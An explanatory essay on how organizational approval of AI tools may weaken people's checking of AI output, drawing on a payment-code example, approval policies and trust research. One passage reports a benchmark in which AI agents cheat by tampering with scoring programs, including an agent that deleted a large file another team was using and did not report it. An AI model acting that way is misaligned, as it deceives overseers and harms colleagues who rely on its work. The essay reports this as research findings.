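# Transitive trust in approved AI tools and the erosion of downstream checks

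## What approving an AI tool covers, and what is checked afterwards

Organizations that let their staff use artificial intelligence (AI) usually keep a list of approved tools, which are AI systems they have formally allowed staff to use for stated purposes. Approving a tool does not establish that any particular output is correct, so other people and programs have to check that later, case by case. Transitive trust means trusting something because a party one trusts has trusted it. The worry is that people whose job is to inspect the output will take the approval as a reason to inspect it less.

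Software development is a good place to look for this because programming teams tend to define their checks explicitly and keep records of them.

### One code change and its checks

Suppose a developer at a company that handles card payments asks an approved coding assistant to make the software retry payment requests that time out. The assistant writes forty lines of code and two tests. The code doesn't account for requests that time out after the bank has already taken the money, so in those cases the retry charges the customer twice.

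An artifact is any piece of work a tool produces, such as those forty lines, a report, a legal draft or a message. The forty lines go through several downstream checks, which are inspections of an artifact by a person or a program between its production and its use.

The developer looks at the change first. She knows what she asked for, so she is best placed to notice that the assistant has solved a different problem or changed files it shouldn't have. She skims the code, sees a tidy loop with a sensible waiting time, and opens a pull request (a proposed code change submitted for review).

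A colleague reviews the pull request and should catch what the code gets wrong about the rest of the system, such as a false assumption, a missing case or a security hole. He is responsible for finding the double charge, but to find it he has to ask what happens if the first request went through, and that question appears nowhere in the forty lines.

Meanwhile the automated tests run. Each test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one, so a set of tests catches changes that break something that used to work and departures from behavior that someone thought to write down. The assistant's two tests simulate a bank that never answers. All the tests pass, but none of them simulates a bank that takes the money and answers late.

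The remaining step is the merge, which accepts the change into the shared code. Suppose the company requires one approving review and a clean test run before a merge. This rule blocks changes that skipped a check, but applying it doesn't involve examining the code.

The double charge is now an escaped defect, meaning that it passed every check and reached use, although nobody broke a rule. Each check has a detection rate, which is the share of the defects reaching it that it catches. For the two human checks, that rate depends partly on how carefully the person looks. If the developer and her colleague looked less carefully because the company had approved the assistant, they relied on an assessment that probably didn't cover payment retries.

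### What approvers examine

Dartmouth, a college in New Hampshire, publishes a grid showing which classes of data each of ten AI products is cleared to handle. The four classes are public, low-risk, medium-risk and high-risk. All ten products are cleared for public and low-risk data, and Adobe Firefly, an image generator, is cleared only for those. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT Team are also cleared for medium-risk data, and most of the others can be used with high-risk data after a review by the information security office. Notes around the grid cover price, which login to use, and whether the vendor trains future models on conversations, but neither the grid nor the notes address whether the products' answers are correct.

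Two rows of the grid cover Dartmouth Chat, an in-house interface through which staff can use either locally run models or commercial models in the cloud. The local models have the wider clearance, presumably because the data stay on campus. Anyone who read the grid as a ranking of quality would conclude that the local models are better, when the commercial ones may well be better.

According to *Using AI Tools with University Data*, from Southern Methodist University (SMU) in Texas, staff may use OpenAI's Codex with private university data, but may use Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf only with public data. This distinction is about data and accounts, so a programmer reviewing a colleague's Codex-written change can't use it to judge whether the change works.

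Georgia Tech's draft *AI Tool Approval Standard* (2026) describes the approval process in unusual detail. Cybersecurity staff assess the technical risks. Procurement staff check the vendor's terms for limits on training with institute data and a guarantee of deletion. Data stewards decide which kinds of data may go in, privacy staff join when the data are sensitive or large in volume, and lawyers advise on intellectual property. The applicant fills in a form with eight items, seven of which cover the product, its edition, its hosting, how people will reach it, and what data they will give it and why. For the eighth, the applicant either writes a few words on keeping a human in charge and on limiting bias and hallucination (fluent output that is false), or simply acknowledges the duty to do so. The process addresses the risk of wrong answers mainly through this assurance from the applicant.

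The same draft includes a fast track, which approves a request without reconvening the experts if they have already accepted the same combination of edition, access route and data. This is reasonable for questions about data, since two identical requests carry much the same risk, but it would make little sense for judging correctness, which varies from task to task.

Other institutions describe approval in similar terms. The University of Waterloo's *Approval & Support* defines an approved tool as one with a university contract, a completed information risk assessment and, if required, a privacy assessment. Appalachian State University's *AI Tools* says data privacy and licensing details are "typically the primary concerns" in a review.

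In 2024, FedRAMP, the US program that authorizes cloud services for federal use on security grounds, drafted a scheme to give generative AI products priority for authorization. The draft included evaluation on pre-defined benchmarks, which would have come a little closer to examining the products' output. After public comment, the General Services Administration announced that it had replaced the benchmarks with model cards, which describe a product's intended uses and limitations (GSA, *Making access to AI a priority*, 2024). Later criteria (FedRAMP, 2025) mention neither benchmarks nor model cards. To get priority, a conversational AI service must offer business features such as single sign-on, keep customers' data separate, show demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the federal council of chief information officers, be available through a government purchasing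 schedule, and be able to meet the security requirements within two months. These criteria determine only which services go first, and authorization is a separate process, but they show which qualities officials wanted to see early.

None of this is negligence, because a security office cannot test every answer that thousands of people will get on subjects it knows nothing about. Even a good benchmark score would only be an average over somebody else's tasks. It makes sense for approvers to examine things users cannot see, such as contracts and data flows, and for users to check the output they get.

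Several institutions make users responsible for checking what approved tools produce. Dartmouth's *Generative AI*, a list of nine practices, tells staff to use the sanctioned tools but advises them to treat output as "a draft from a capable but unverified colleague", check sources and test code. It also warns against letting AI modify production systems without human review. The Government of British Columbia's *How to review generative AI outputs* says that even inside the province's protected version of Copilot Chat, "it's still your responsibility to check the output". Queen's University, in Ontario, attaches a similar notice to LibreChat, a chat interface it developed itself.

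But these warnings mostly go to the person using the AI tool. In the payments example, that is the developer. Her colleague, who receives the code later and may never have opened the approval page, gets no such reminder. The eighth practice on Dartmouth's list is for staff to note where AI contributed materially to a piece of work, partly so that colleagues can evaluate it. Such a note is a small piece of provenance, the record of who or what produced an artifact and how. The colleague would learn from it that the code came from an AI tool, but he would still have to decide how closely to read it.

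### The model can change after the approval

An approval is dated and applies to a named product. Georgia Tech's draft limits each approval to one edition and licensing tier, and to specified data, users and purposes, so clearance for the enterprise edition does not extend to the free one. The listed terms do not include the version of the underlying model, even though the model writes the code.

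Vendors change models often, and some products now choose among several for the user. In June 2026, GitHub extended automatic model selection in Copilot Chat to every plan on its website and mobile app (*Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users*, 2026). The software picks a model based on how complex the request is and which models are available, which at the time included GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Two questions from the same developer on the same afternoon can therefore go to different models. The choice stays within the organization's policies, but GitHub's *Auto model selection* warns that "Available models may change over time."

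A tool's defaults can also change without the administrator doing anything. In January 2026, Microsoft turned on Anthropic's models by default in its Copilot products for most commercial customers, but not for those in the European Union or the United Kingdom, according to itelio's *Coming Soon*, a repost of a Microsoft customer notice. Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* gave eligible customers until July 24, 2026 to opt out before models operated by OpenAI became available in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

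The University of Waterloo reviews approved tools again every five years or at contract renewal, and also after major changes in the vendor, the features or the handling of data. A new company processing the university's data would clearly prompt a new review, but a new model from the same company, under the same contract and data terms, might not, even though it could change the output more. SMU warns its staff that a tool approved today "may have different capabilities or requirements in the future". Dartmouth tells people to install the most current version, which is good security advice but also means that the model in use differs more and more from the one the approvers saw.

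Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched in December 2026, gives one measure of how much a change of model can matter. Its reward hacking benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was assigned to free space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

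| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |

The highest figure for a Google model is nearly eight times the lowest. Gray Swan dated its reports on the two Gemini 4 models six days apart, and one model cheated more than twice as often as the other. An approval that names only the vendor or the product family could cover any of these models.

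The confidence intervals for these figures are wide (Faisal gives 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the gap between the two OpenAI models means little. Cheating in a test scenario is also different from a bug in merged code, so 8.0% is not the share of bad pull requests. Replacing a model can improve results, as Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5. Rankings also depend on the hazard. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. The comparison does show that models from one vendor can behave very differently on the same tasks, and a reviewer who knows only that the tool is approved cannot tell which behavior to expect.

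### Terms, and three separate questions

If the colleague reviewing the payment code reasons that the security office is careful, that it approved the assistant, and that the code is therefore probably sound, his trust is transitive. The last step is weak because the security office examined something other than the code.

Organizations sometimes extend trust in this way on purpose and within limits. When a vendor that Georgia Tech has already approved adds an AI feature to its software, the institute skips a full new review of the vendor but still examines the feature. The reviewer who accepts the code because the tool was approved does not examine the code itself.

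Two older terms describe what may happen to a user's attention. Automation bias is following automated advice instead of checking for oneself, and so accepting its errors or missing what it leaves out. Complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its actual error rate warrants. Someone who reads less because the tool has become more accurate is therefore complacent only if they read less than the remaining errors warrant. Over-reliance is the outcome when a person accepts a wrong output on a particular occasion.

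Zero trust is a computer security principle under which a system evaluates each request on current evidence rather than accepting it because of where it comes from. For the payment code, that would mean requiring the same proof of correct behavior whether an approved assistant, an unapproved one or the company's best engineer wrote it.

Three questions about approval are easily confused and need to be kept separate: whether people trust the output more, whether they check it less, and whether more errors get through. Researchers can measure trust by asking people or by seeing how often they accept the output. They can measure checking through behavior, such as minutes spent, files opened, tests run, and comments written. To measure whether more errors get through, they have to know where the errors are, which usually means planting them or tracing later failures back to the change that caused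 them.

How much a reviewer trusts a tool, how carefully they check its output, and how many mistakes they catch can vary independently. A reviewer may think highly of a tool and still read every line because the team's rules require it. Another may spend as long as ever on review but miss more mistakes, because they are now harder to see in clean, conventional code.

Reviewers can check less carefully without letting more defects escape if the tool produces fewer defects. If 100 defects reach a review that catches 60% of them, 40 escape. If a better tool halves the number of defects to 50 and reviewers relax until they catch only 20%, 40 still escape. Reviewers would report more trust in a survey and might spend less effort, but customers would see no difference. If the detection rate fell only to 40%, 30 defects would escape, which is fewer than before despite the less careful review.

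## How approval of a tool becomes trust in its output

The colleague who reviews the payment code would probably never put his reasoning into words, but it might go like this:

1. I trust my employer to choose tools carefully.
2. My employer approved this coding assistant.
3. So it is a good assistant.
4. It wrote this code, so the code is probably right.

Sensible people reason this way on most working days, but the word "good" changes meaning partway through the argument. In the third line, it can only mean that the assistant passed the employer's review, which mostly concerned contracts and data. In the fourth, it means that the assistant writes correct code. Nobody at the company made that judgment; the reviewer added it himself, probably without noticing.

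The fourth line also moves from a tool to a single piece of its work. Suppose the company had tested the assistant and found that 95 of every 100 changes it wrote were sound. That figure would help the company decide how many hours to set aside for review. But it is the same for every change, so it can't help a reviewer pick out the five bad ones.

### When trust can pass along a chain

Computer scientists encountered this problem in the 1990s while working out how parties on a network could vouch for one another. Bruce Christianson and William Harbison disputed the common assumption that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C, in *Why Isn't Trust Transitive?* (1996). If trust worked that way, B could add to the things A relies on without A's consent, and sometimes without A's knowledge. They also argued that supposed proofs of transitivity confuse trust with other relations that are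 transitive.

In the payments company, B is the security office. When the office adds an assistant to the approved list, the reviewer may start relying on a model he has never assessed. If the vendor later replaces the model, he relies on the new one too, and he may never hear about the change.

Still, people act on recommendations all the time, often with good results. In *Semantic Constraints for Trust Transitivity* (2005), Audun Jøsang and Simon Pope set out when this is reasonable. They distinguish functional trust, which is trusting someone to do a job, from referral trust, which is trusting someone to recommend a person for the job. You can trust a friend to recommend a dentist without trusting the friend to fix your teeth. For trust to pass along a chain, the last link has to be functional trust, every earlier link has to be referral trust, and all of them have to concern the same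 purpose.

Jøsang also gave a rule for how much trust arrives at the end of the chain. In his system, called subjective logic, an opinion has three parts that add up to 1: belief, disbelief, and uncertainty, which stands for missing evidence. Say the reviewer's opinion of the security office as a recommender is 0.8 belief and 0.2 uncertainty. The office's opinion that the assistant handles customer data properly is 0.9 belief and 0.1 disbelief. The rule discounts the office's opinion by the reviewer's belief in the office:

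- belief: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72
- disbelief: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- uncertainty: the remaining 0.20

The reviewer is less sure than the office, mostly because he doesn't know how reliable the office is. Each further link in the chain would make him less sure.

The 0.72 is a degree of belief that the assistant handles data properly. It is not a 72% chance that the code is right, because the two links would then concern different properties. If the reviewer asked the office whether the assistant gets payment retries right, the office could honestly say only that it doesn't know. In Jøsang's terms, that is an opinion of 0 belief, 0 disbelief and 1 uncertainty. The same rule then gives 0.8 × 0 = 0 belief and 1 uncertainty. The result would be the same if the reviewer trusted the office completely, at 1 instead of 0.8.

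A reviewer has some reason to treat approval as evidence of quality. A company is unlikely to keep paying for an assistant whose code never works, and some team presumably tried the assistant before asking for approval. But this evidence is weak, and anyone who has used the assistant for an afternoon on similar code has better evidence.

*The Sanction of Authority* (Bran Knowles and John Richards, 2021) offers one explanation for why people rely on a tool's approval, although it concerns the general public. Most people can't assess an AI system and may not even know when one affects them. Knowles and Richards argue that public trust therefore depends on institutions that can guarantee such systems are trustworthy, and they attribute public distrust to the weakness of those institutions. Deferring to a competent authority is a reasonable division of labor for a member of the public, but a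 code reviewer has the code available and is paid to examine it.

### An HR assistant at a large company

*AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez et al., 2026) provides some direct evidence that employees reason this way. The researchers studied a technology company with more than 300,000 staff that was introducing a search tool for human resources (HR) questions. The tool searches the company's HR articles and, if it finds enough material, writes an answer with links to the sources. Otherwise, it lists search results. The old search system stayed available. The researchers analyzed search logs from both systems, surveyed 25 employees and interviewed ten people.

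One interviewee, who worked on pay and HR software, said colleagues "innately trust things internally" and expect a company system to give the correct answer. The same person thought people were "trusting AI too much". Ali and colleagues conclude that employees sometimes trusted the tool's answers because they came through an approved company platform, without looking at the sources. Thirteen of the 25 survey respondents said they never or rarely clicked on the sources.

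This fits the four-line argument well, but it is weak evidence. The interviewee was describing other people. The survey figure doesn't show why people didn't open the sources, and Ali and colleagues point out that sometimes the answer was enough for what the person needed. The 25 weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, 13 of 25 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about a third to 70%. Six of the ten interviewees had worked on the project. The researchers also didn't measure how many wrong answers employees acted on.

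The study also didn't include an unapproved tool for comparison. Employees rated their trust in the new tool at an average of 3.92 out of 5 and in the old one at 3.72, but both are official company systems, so approval can't explain the small gap.

The researchers also found plenty of checking. The other 12 people in the survey opened sources sometimes or often. Interviewees described comparing answers with the old system, and asking colleagues, managers or HR when a question was complicated or a lot depended on it. One interviewee, who was responsible for the company's generative AI product, said "I will not sell my house because of an AI answer", and added that the company always tells users the risk is on them. In the search logs, people clicked on a result more often when the tool displayed an AI answer than when it didn't, but a click doesn't show that they were checking the answer.

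Employees also have better reason to trust an internal tool here than in the payments case. The employer is the authority on its own leave policy, and the HR tool draws on the employer's documents, so an employee who trusts the tool because it is official is at least relying on the right authority. At the payments company, no official document settles whether forty new lines of code will charge a customer twice. The HR tool can still give a wrong answer because an article is out of date, badly tagged or written for another country, and employees complained about this kind of disorder.

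### Experiments with certification seals

Researchers have to vary approval to find out whether approval itself changes what people think. The closest such experiments concern certification seals, which a third party awards to products that pass an audit. Like someone reading a list of approved tools, the user sees the result of someone else's examination.

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 302 people in Switzerland. Each person picked one high-stakes use of AI (a medical diagnosis, a job application or a loan) and one lower-stakes use (choosing music, planning a route or comparing prices), then rated how much they would trust the AI in each, from 0 to 100. They then rated the same scenarios again, supposing that the AI had earned the Swiss Digital Trust Label, a real certification seal. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5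 in the high-stakes scenarios and from 66.7 to 73.3 in the others.

The study had no control group. Participants answered the same question before and after a presentation about a trust label, and part of the rise could come from their guessing which way their answers were supposed to move.

The seal's 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability (which includes keeping the service running) and fair treatment of users. The seal doesn't certify how often the AI is right, yet median trust rose in every scenario, including medical diagnosis. Much as the reviewer did, people treated a check on how a system is run as a reason to trust its answers.

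Some of the 12 people interviewed for the study worried that a seal without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust", and one wanted a criterion showing that the AI had been correct 99% of the time rather than 80%. Others had misread the seal, and only two of the 12 said that "fair user interaction" covered what they had expected. An approved-tools page that only marks a product as approved leaves readers to guess even more about what the approval covers.

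By contrast, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online study, found that seals generally made no difference to how much people trusted an AI system. Trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Jøsang's rule would predict this, since a recommendation from someone you don't trust adds almost nothing, but people who trust institutions may also be more willing to trust in general. If the same holds at work, approval will sway people most in organizations whose security office has a good reputation.

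A graded trust label can lower trust as well as raise it. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label grading their trustworthiness. The better the grade, the more people trusted the product, the more they wanted to use it and the more they would pay for it. They rated unlabelled products about the same as those with a middling grade. People who know nothing about a product seem to assume it is average, and a list that only divides tools into approved and unapproved doesn't show them how far above or below average a tool is.

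All three studies measured trust, or things close to it, such as willingness to use or buy. None shows whether people with more trust checked less.

*Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the consulting firm OwnYourAI, describes an online experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, those given a certified system trusted it about 11% more than the others did and scored about 5% lower on vigilance. They hadn't yet had anything to check, so the lower score reflects their attitude rather than checks they skipped.

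Once people had used the system, its actual reliability mattered most for both trust and vigilance, and certification no longer directly affected either. People were more disappointed when a certified system performed badly, which lowered their trust. Certification still affected reliance by helping people follow correct advice from unreliable systems more often. OwnYourAI's summary gives no matching figure for wrong advice, so we can't tell from it whether more errors got through.

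If experience overrides a seal this quickly, approval may matter most to people who have little experience with the tool. It may also matter more where errors are slow to surface. A participant identifying bacteria can find out within minutes that the system is unreliable, but the colleague who approved the payment code may not hear about the double charge for weeks, or ever, if another team handles the complaints.

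### What employees report about checking

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, is the largest survey of whether employees check AI output. It covered all kinds of AI tools and more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who use AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it.

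The 66% includes 24% who said they had done this "rarely" and 42% who did it sometimes or more often. Someone who once sent an AI-written out-of-office message without checking it could be among the 66%. The researchers call such behavior complacent, but they didn't compare it with how often the tools were wrong, so it may not be complacency in the strict sense. In addition, 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. That figure covers only the mistakes that people noticed and were willing to report.

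Most of the employees who used AI were using free public tools such as ChatGPT rather than tools from their employer, and only about two in five said their organization had a policy on generative AI. A lot of the unchecked output must therefore have come from tools that no employer had approved, so the 66% does not prove that approval makes people careless. People also skip checks for other reasons, including the loss of attention that sets in when a tool is usually right. Strain at work is probably another, since employees who felt more of it also reported more complacent use (a correlation of 0.31).

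Gillespie and colleagues also modeled what predicts critical engagement among employees whose organizations use AI. Critical engagement is how regularly employees do things such as verify output, consider a tool's limitations and ask themselves whether they are using it appropriately. Each coefficient below shows how strongly one factor is associated with critical engagement when the other factors are held constant.

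| Factor | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of AI and skill in using it | 0.41 |
| Trust in AI at work | −0.24 |
| Performance benefits from AI | 0.21 |
| Responsible AI governance | 0.11 |
| Negative effects of AI at work | 0.06 |

The negative coefficient for trust means that, among employees who are alike on the other factors, those who trust AI more tend to examine it less. If approval raises trust, as some of the seal experiments suggest, it could therefore reduce checking.

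Governance is correlated in the opposite direction, though, and approving tools is usually part of governance. Gillespie and colleagues measured governance by asking employees whether their organization has policies on responsible use, monitors its AI systems, protects data, names people who are accountable for AI, and tells staff when AI informs decisions about them. An organization with a careful approval process probably does several of these things too. The approval may make its staff trust the tools more, while the other practices may make them examine the output more.

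If the coefficients described causes, an approval program that raised governance by one unit and trust by half a unit would change critical engagement by 0.11 − 0.12 = −0.01, which is almost nothing. A smaller rise in trust would make people engage more critically than before, and a larger rise would make them engage less critically. A survey at one point in time can't establish causes, and employees who check carefully may be more likely to notice their employer's policies. But the data don't support the assumption that approval reduces checking overall.

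The results for training were also mixed. Employees with AI training were more likely to report complacent or inappropriate use than those without (63% against 46%), even after the researchers accounted for how often people used AI. They were also more likely to engage critically most of the time (53% against 40%). The same person can do both, checking an important report line by line but sending a routine email unchecked. An average across someone's work doesn't show which tasks they check, which is what matters for a payment system.

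Rules don't reliably control behavior either. Employees reported uploading company information or copyrighted material to public AI tools most often in organizations that had banned generative AI (67%), compared with 56% where there was a policy and 33% where there was none. Some organizations may have introduced bans because staff were already doing this, so the bans may not have caused the higher rate. Still, having a policy is poor evidence that people follow it, and this presumably applies to policies on checking output too.

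The survey can't be used to compare employees who use a tool their employer provided with employees who do similar work using one they chose themselves, because the 66% figure combines the two groups. Even a survey that separated them would have to control for the type of task, since employers provide tools for some tasks and not for others.

### How little research tests approval directly

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on whether people notice false output from AI systems that an organization stands behind, a category that includes employers' knowledge tools, customer-service chatbots and medical assistants. It separates skepticism (recognizing that an answer may be wrong or need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). It also distinguishes trying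 to verify an answer from succeeding, because a person can look something up and still miss the error.

Most researchers have measured only the last step, reliance. All 18 studies in the review's main table examine it, while six examine verification and two examine skepticism. So when people in an experiment accept a wrong answer, it is often unclear whether they never doubted it, doubted it but didn't check, or checked and missed the problem, and an employer would need a different remedy for each.

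Blanchard and colleagues argue that promoting a tool as already vetted "invites users to treat its output as checked", but they cite no experiment that tested this. They also found that general warnings about AI errors have weak and mixed effects. In one trial with medical students, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how far the students followed its diagnostic advice. Universities and governments attach similar warnings to their approved tools, and these may do little to offset whatever trust the approval creates.

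Researchers could test the effect of approval directly with a simple experiment. They would give two groups of employees the same output with the same planted errors, tell only one group that their employer had approved the tool, and record which sources people opened and which errors they found. Blanchard and colleagues write that direct studies of how consumers doubt, check and use false output from organization-backed advisors in real settings "remain rare". They also say the field has not yet established whether such advisors make people less careful than a conventional search or a non-AI source would.

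## Why people check a mostly reliable tool less

People have a reason to check a tool less when it is usually right, whether or not their employer has approved it. Some of this drop in checking is sensible, because looking for errors that aren't there wastes time, but some is complacency.

### Two kinds of error

Psychologists who study automation distinguish errors of commission, in which a person acts on the system's wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis classes accepting a duplicated routine as an error of commission and overlooking a missing test as an error of omission.

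In the payments example, the colleague makes an error of omission. The forty lines do what they appear to do, but they lack a case, and he would have to think of that case himself to notice it's missing. Spinellis points out that programmers usually can't get a change to unfamiliar code working without understanding the code, but reviewers can approve a change they only think they understand. This is a particular risk when a language model wrote the change, because it looks plausible even where it's faulty.

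The standard account of why attention drops is *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of experiments on people working with automated systems. Earlier researchers had mostly treated complacency as a lapse of attention and automation bias as faulty decision-making. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that attention is central to both.

Complacency appeared in the experiments when people had several tasks to do at once. They shifted their attention from the automated task, which seemed to be going fine, to the manual tasks that required it. Because a reliable system rarely fails, a lapse in attention usually has no consequences, which encourages more lapses. In some experiments on automation bias, people opened all the information that contradicted the system's advice but still followed the advice, apparently without taking in what they had read.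 Counting the files a reviewer opened can therefore overstate how much they checked.

Both experts and novices showed complacency and automation bias. Practice didn't eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. The systems in those experiments are old and much simpler than a coding assistant, but the reviewer at the payments company is in a similar position because he has his own work to finish and the AI-written code has been fine so far.

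### When checking pays

Suppose a tool's output is wrong with probability *p*. A check catches an error with probability *d*, an error that gets through costs *L*, and the check itself costs *c*. On average, one check prevents a loss of *p* × *d* × *L*, so checking pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a review takes $15 of someone's time and catches 60% of errors, and each error that gets through costs $1,000. If *p* is the chance that a change contains an error, each review prevents an average loss of *p* × $600, so reviews break even when *p* is 2.5%. If the tool is wrong 1% of the time, 100 reviews cost $1,500 and prevent $600 of losses. A reviewer who stops reading that tool's changes will let errors through, but isn't being complacent, because the reviews would cost more than the losses they prevent.

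Whether checking is worthwhile depends heavily on how much an error costs. If a double charge costs the company $20,000 in refunds and lost customers, checking saves money whenever more than one change in 800 contains such an error.

People can also get *p* wrong. A reviewer who believes that 1% of changes are faulty, when the true figure is 4%, saves $15 by skipping a review that would have prevented $24 of losses. This mistake is easy to make because even if 5% of changes were faulty and he caught 60% of the faults, he would find none in 50 changes about 22% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 2.5%, he would have to review about 200 changes without finding a fault, and the vendor might replace the model before he finished. After he stops reviewing, he no longer collects evidence about whether that was the right decision.

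Even a reviewer who knows the correct average fault rate can check too little. Suppose that 90 of every 100 changes are routine, each with a 0.5% chance of a fault, and the other ten touch payments, each with a 15.5% chance. The average is 2%, which is under the threshold, so a reviewer who goes by the average checks nothing. Checking all 100 would cost $1,500 and prevent $1,200 of losses, but checking only the ten payment changes would cost $150 and prevent $930. The reviewer can't identify those ten from the tool's approval.

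People estimate *p* from whatever cues they have. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists several that research has found misleading. Users take fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests (tests of small pieces of a program). The payment code passed all its tests. A cue is useful only if it appears less often in wrong outputs than in right ones, and language models write fluently in both.

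In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents said they adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One participant described deliberately engaging less when a task didn't deserve more effort. Another realized that their checking had slipped only when the AI cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it". These accounts support both explanations, that people choose to check less to save effort and that their checking slips without their noticing. They may not separate the two well, since people can't report a lapse they never noticed.

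### Rare errors are harder to find

The calculation above treats the detection rate as fixed, but research on visual search suggests that it falls as errors become rarer. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues described this rare-target effect in 2005. In an illustration Wolfe based on his laboratory results, a typical searcher misses about four of 20 bags containing weapons in a stack of 40 X-ray images, but eight or nine when the same 20 bags are in a stack of 1,000 (WBUR, 2011).

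According to Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, the usual explanation is that when targets are rare, people demand stronger evidence before reporting one and give up sooner on images where they haven't found anything. Some misses may also be hasty responses, since people can catch their mistakes when given a chance to correct their last answer.

A tool that makes far fewer errors will usually leave fewer in the finished work, although reviewers catch a smaller share of them.

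Very rare errors may be the exception. In a study of people playing a baggage-screening game, players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If the frequencies were exactly 1% and 0.15%, 10,000 bags would contain 100 of a common item and 15 of a rare one. Players would miss eight of the common item and 11 of the rare one. The items also differed in other ways, such as how hard they were to see, so this is only a rough indication that rarity can cancel out the benefit of fewer errors.

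Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, noted that players seemed to respond to how often each item appeared. Code reviewers might do the same, staying alert to the small bugs they find every week but missing a duplicate payment bug because they see one only once in several years. But spotting a knife in an image is a different skill from working out what happens when a bank's response arrives late, so the effect may not be the same size in code review.

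A falling detection rate also makes checking less worthwhile. If the rarity of errors cut *d* from 60% to 30% in the earlier example, the break-even error rate would double to 5%. A reviewer who no longer finds errors would then have a stronger economic case for not checking at all, even though he finds none partly because he has stopped looking hard.

### Better AI, less effort

Checking takes up a reviewer's own time, while most of the harm from a missed error falls on the company. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, study how this kind of mismatch affects the design of AI. They model an organization that can let either a person or an AI make decisions. The AI's choices may serve the organization better, but a person without the power to decide has less reason to put effort into learning what each option is worth.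 When the organization needs that effort, it is more likely to leave decisions to the person and to invest less in the AI's reliability, and it may even adopt a biased AI.

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, works out a related model for recruiters and then tests it. In the model, an AI gives each job candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1. Good candidates' scores follow the density *a* × *s*^(*a*−1), and bad candidates' scores follow its mirror image, so a higher *a* means a more precise AI. The recruiter can follow the AI or pay a cost *C* to find out the truth, where a correct decision is worth 1. Paying is worthwhile only if the score leaves the probability that the candidate is good somewhere between *C* and 1 − *C*. With *C* at 0.1 and half the candidates good, the model gives these results:

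| Accuracy of the AI alone | Cases where the recruiter just follows it | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 87.5% | 59% | 1.6% |
| 96.9% | 90% | 0.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

Wrong decisions are most common with a fairly good AI, because it is convincing enough that the recruiter usually doesn't investigate, but still makes a fair number of mistakes. The recruiter is acting sensibly, because moving from the 75% AI to the 87.5% one cuts the share of candidates he has to investigate from 80% to 41%, and he values that more than he minds the extra errors. An employer who cared only about errors would prefer the worse AI. For simplicity, Dell'Acqua's model assumes that investigating always reveals the truth, so a recruiter with a useless AI never errs. Real recruiters are far less accurate, even when they investigate.

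For his experiment in the early 2020s, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge candidates' math ability from 44 résumés each. The experiment used data from people who had taken a standardized test. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or a prediction algorithm that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Recruiters knew roughly how accurate their algorithm was. They practiced on 12 résumés with feedback, and the other 32 counted.

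Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each résumé, compared with about 30 seconds for those with the 75% algorithm and about 19 for those with the 85% algorithm. The gap between the two AI groups is too large to put down to chance, but the 85% group didn't spend measurably less time than the group without AI. The clearest effect was therefore that the weaker algorithm made recruiters look longer.

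The accuracy results are weaker. Recruiters without AI made the right decision 72.3% of the time, against 75.4% with the worse algorithm and 74.4% with the better one. The one-point gap between the two algorithms could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The group with the worse algorithm did better on a ten-point score that also accounted for recruiters' confidence (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

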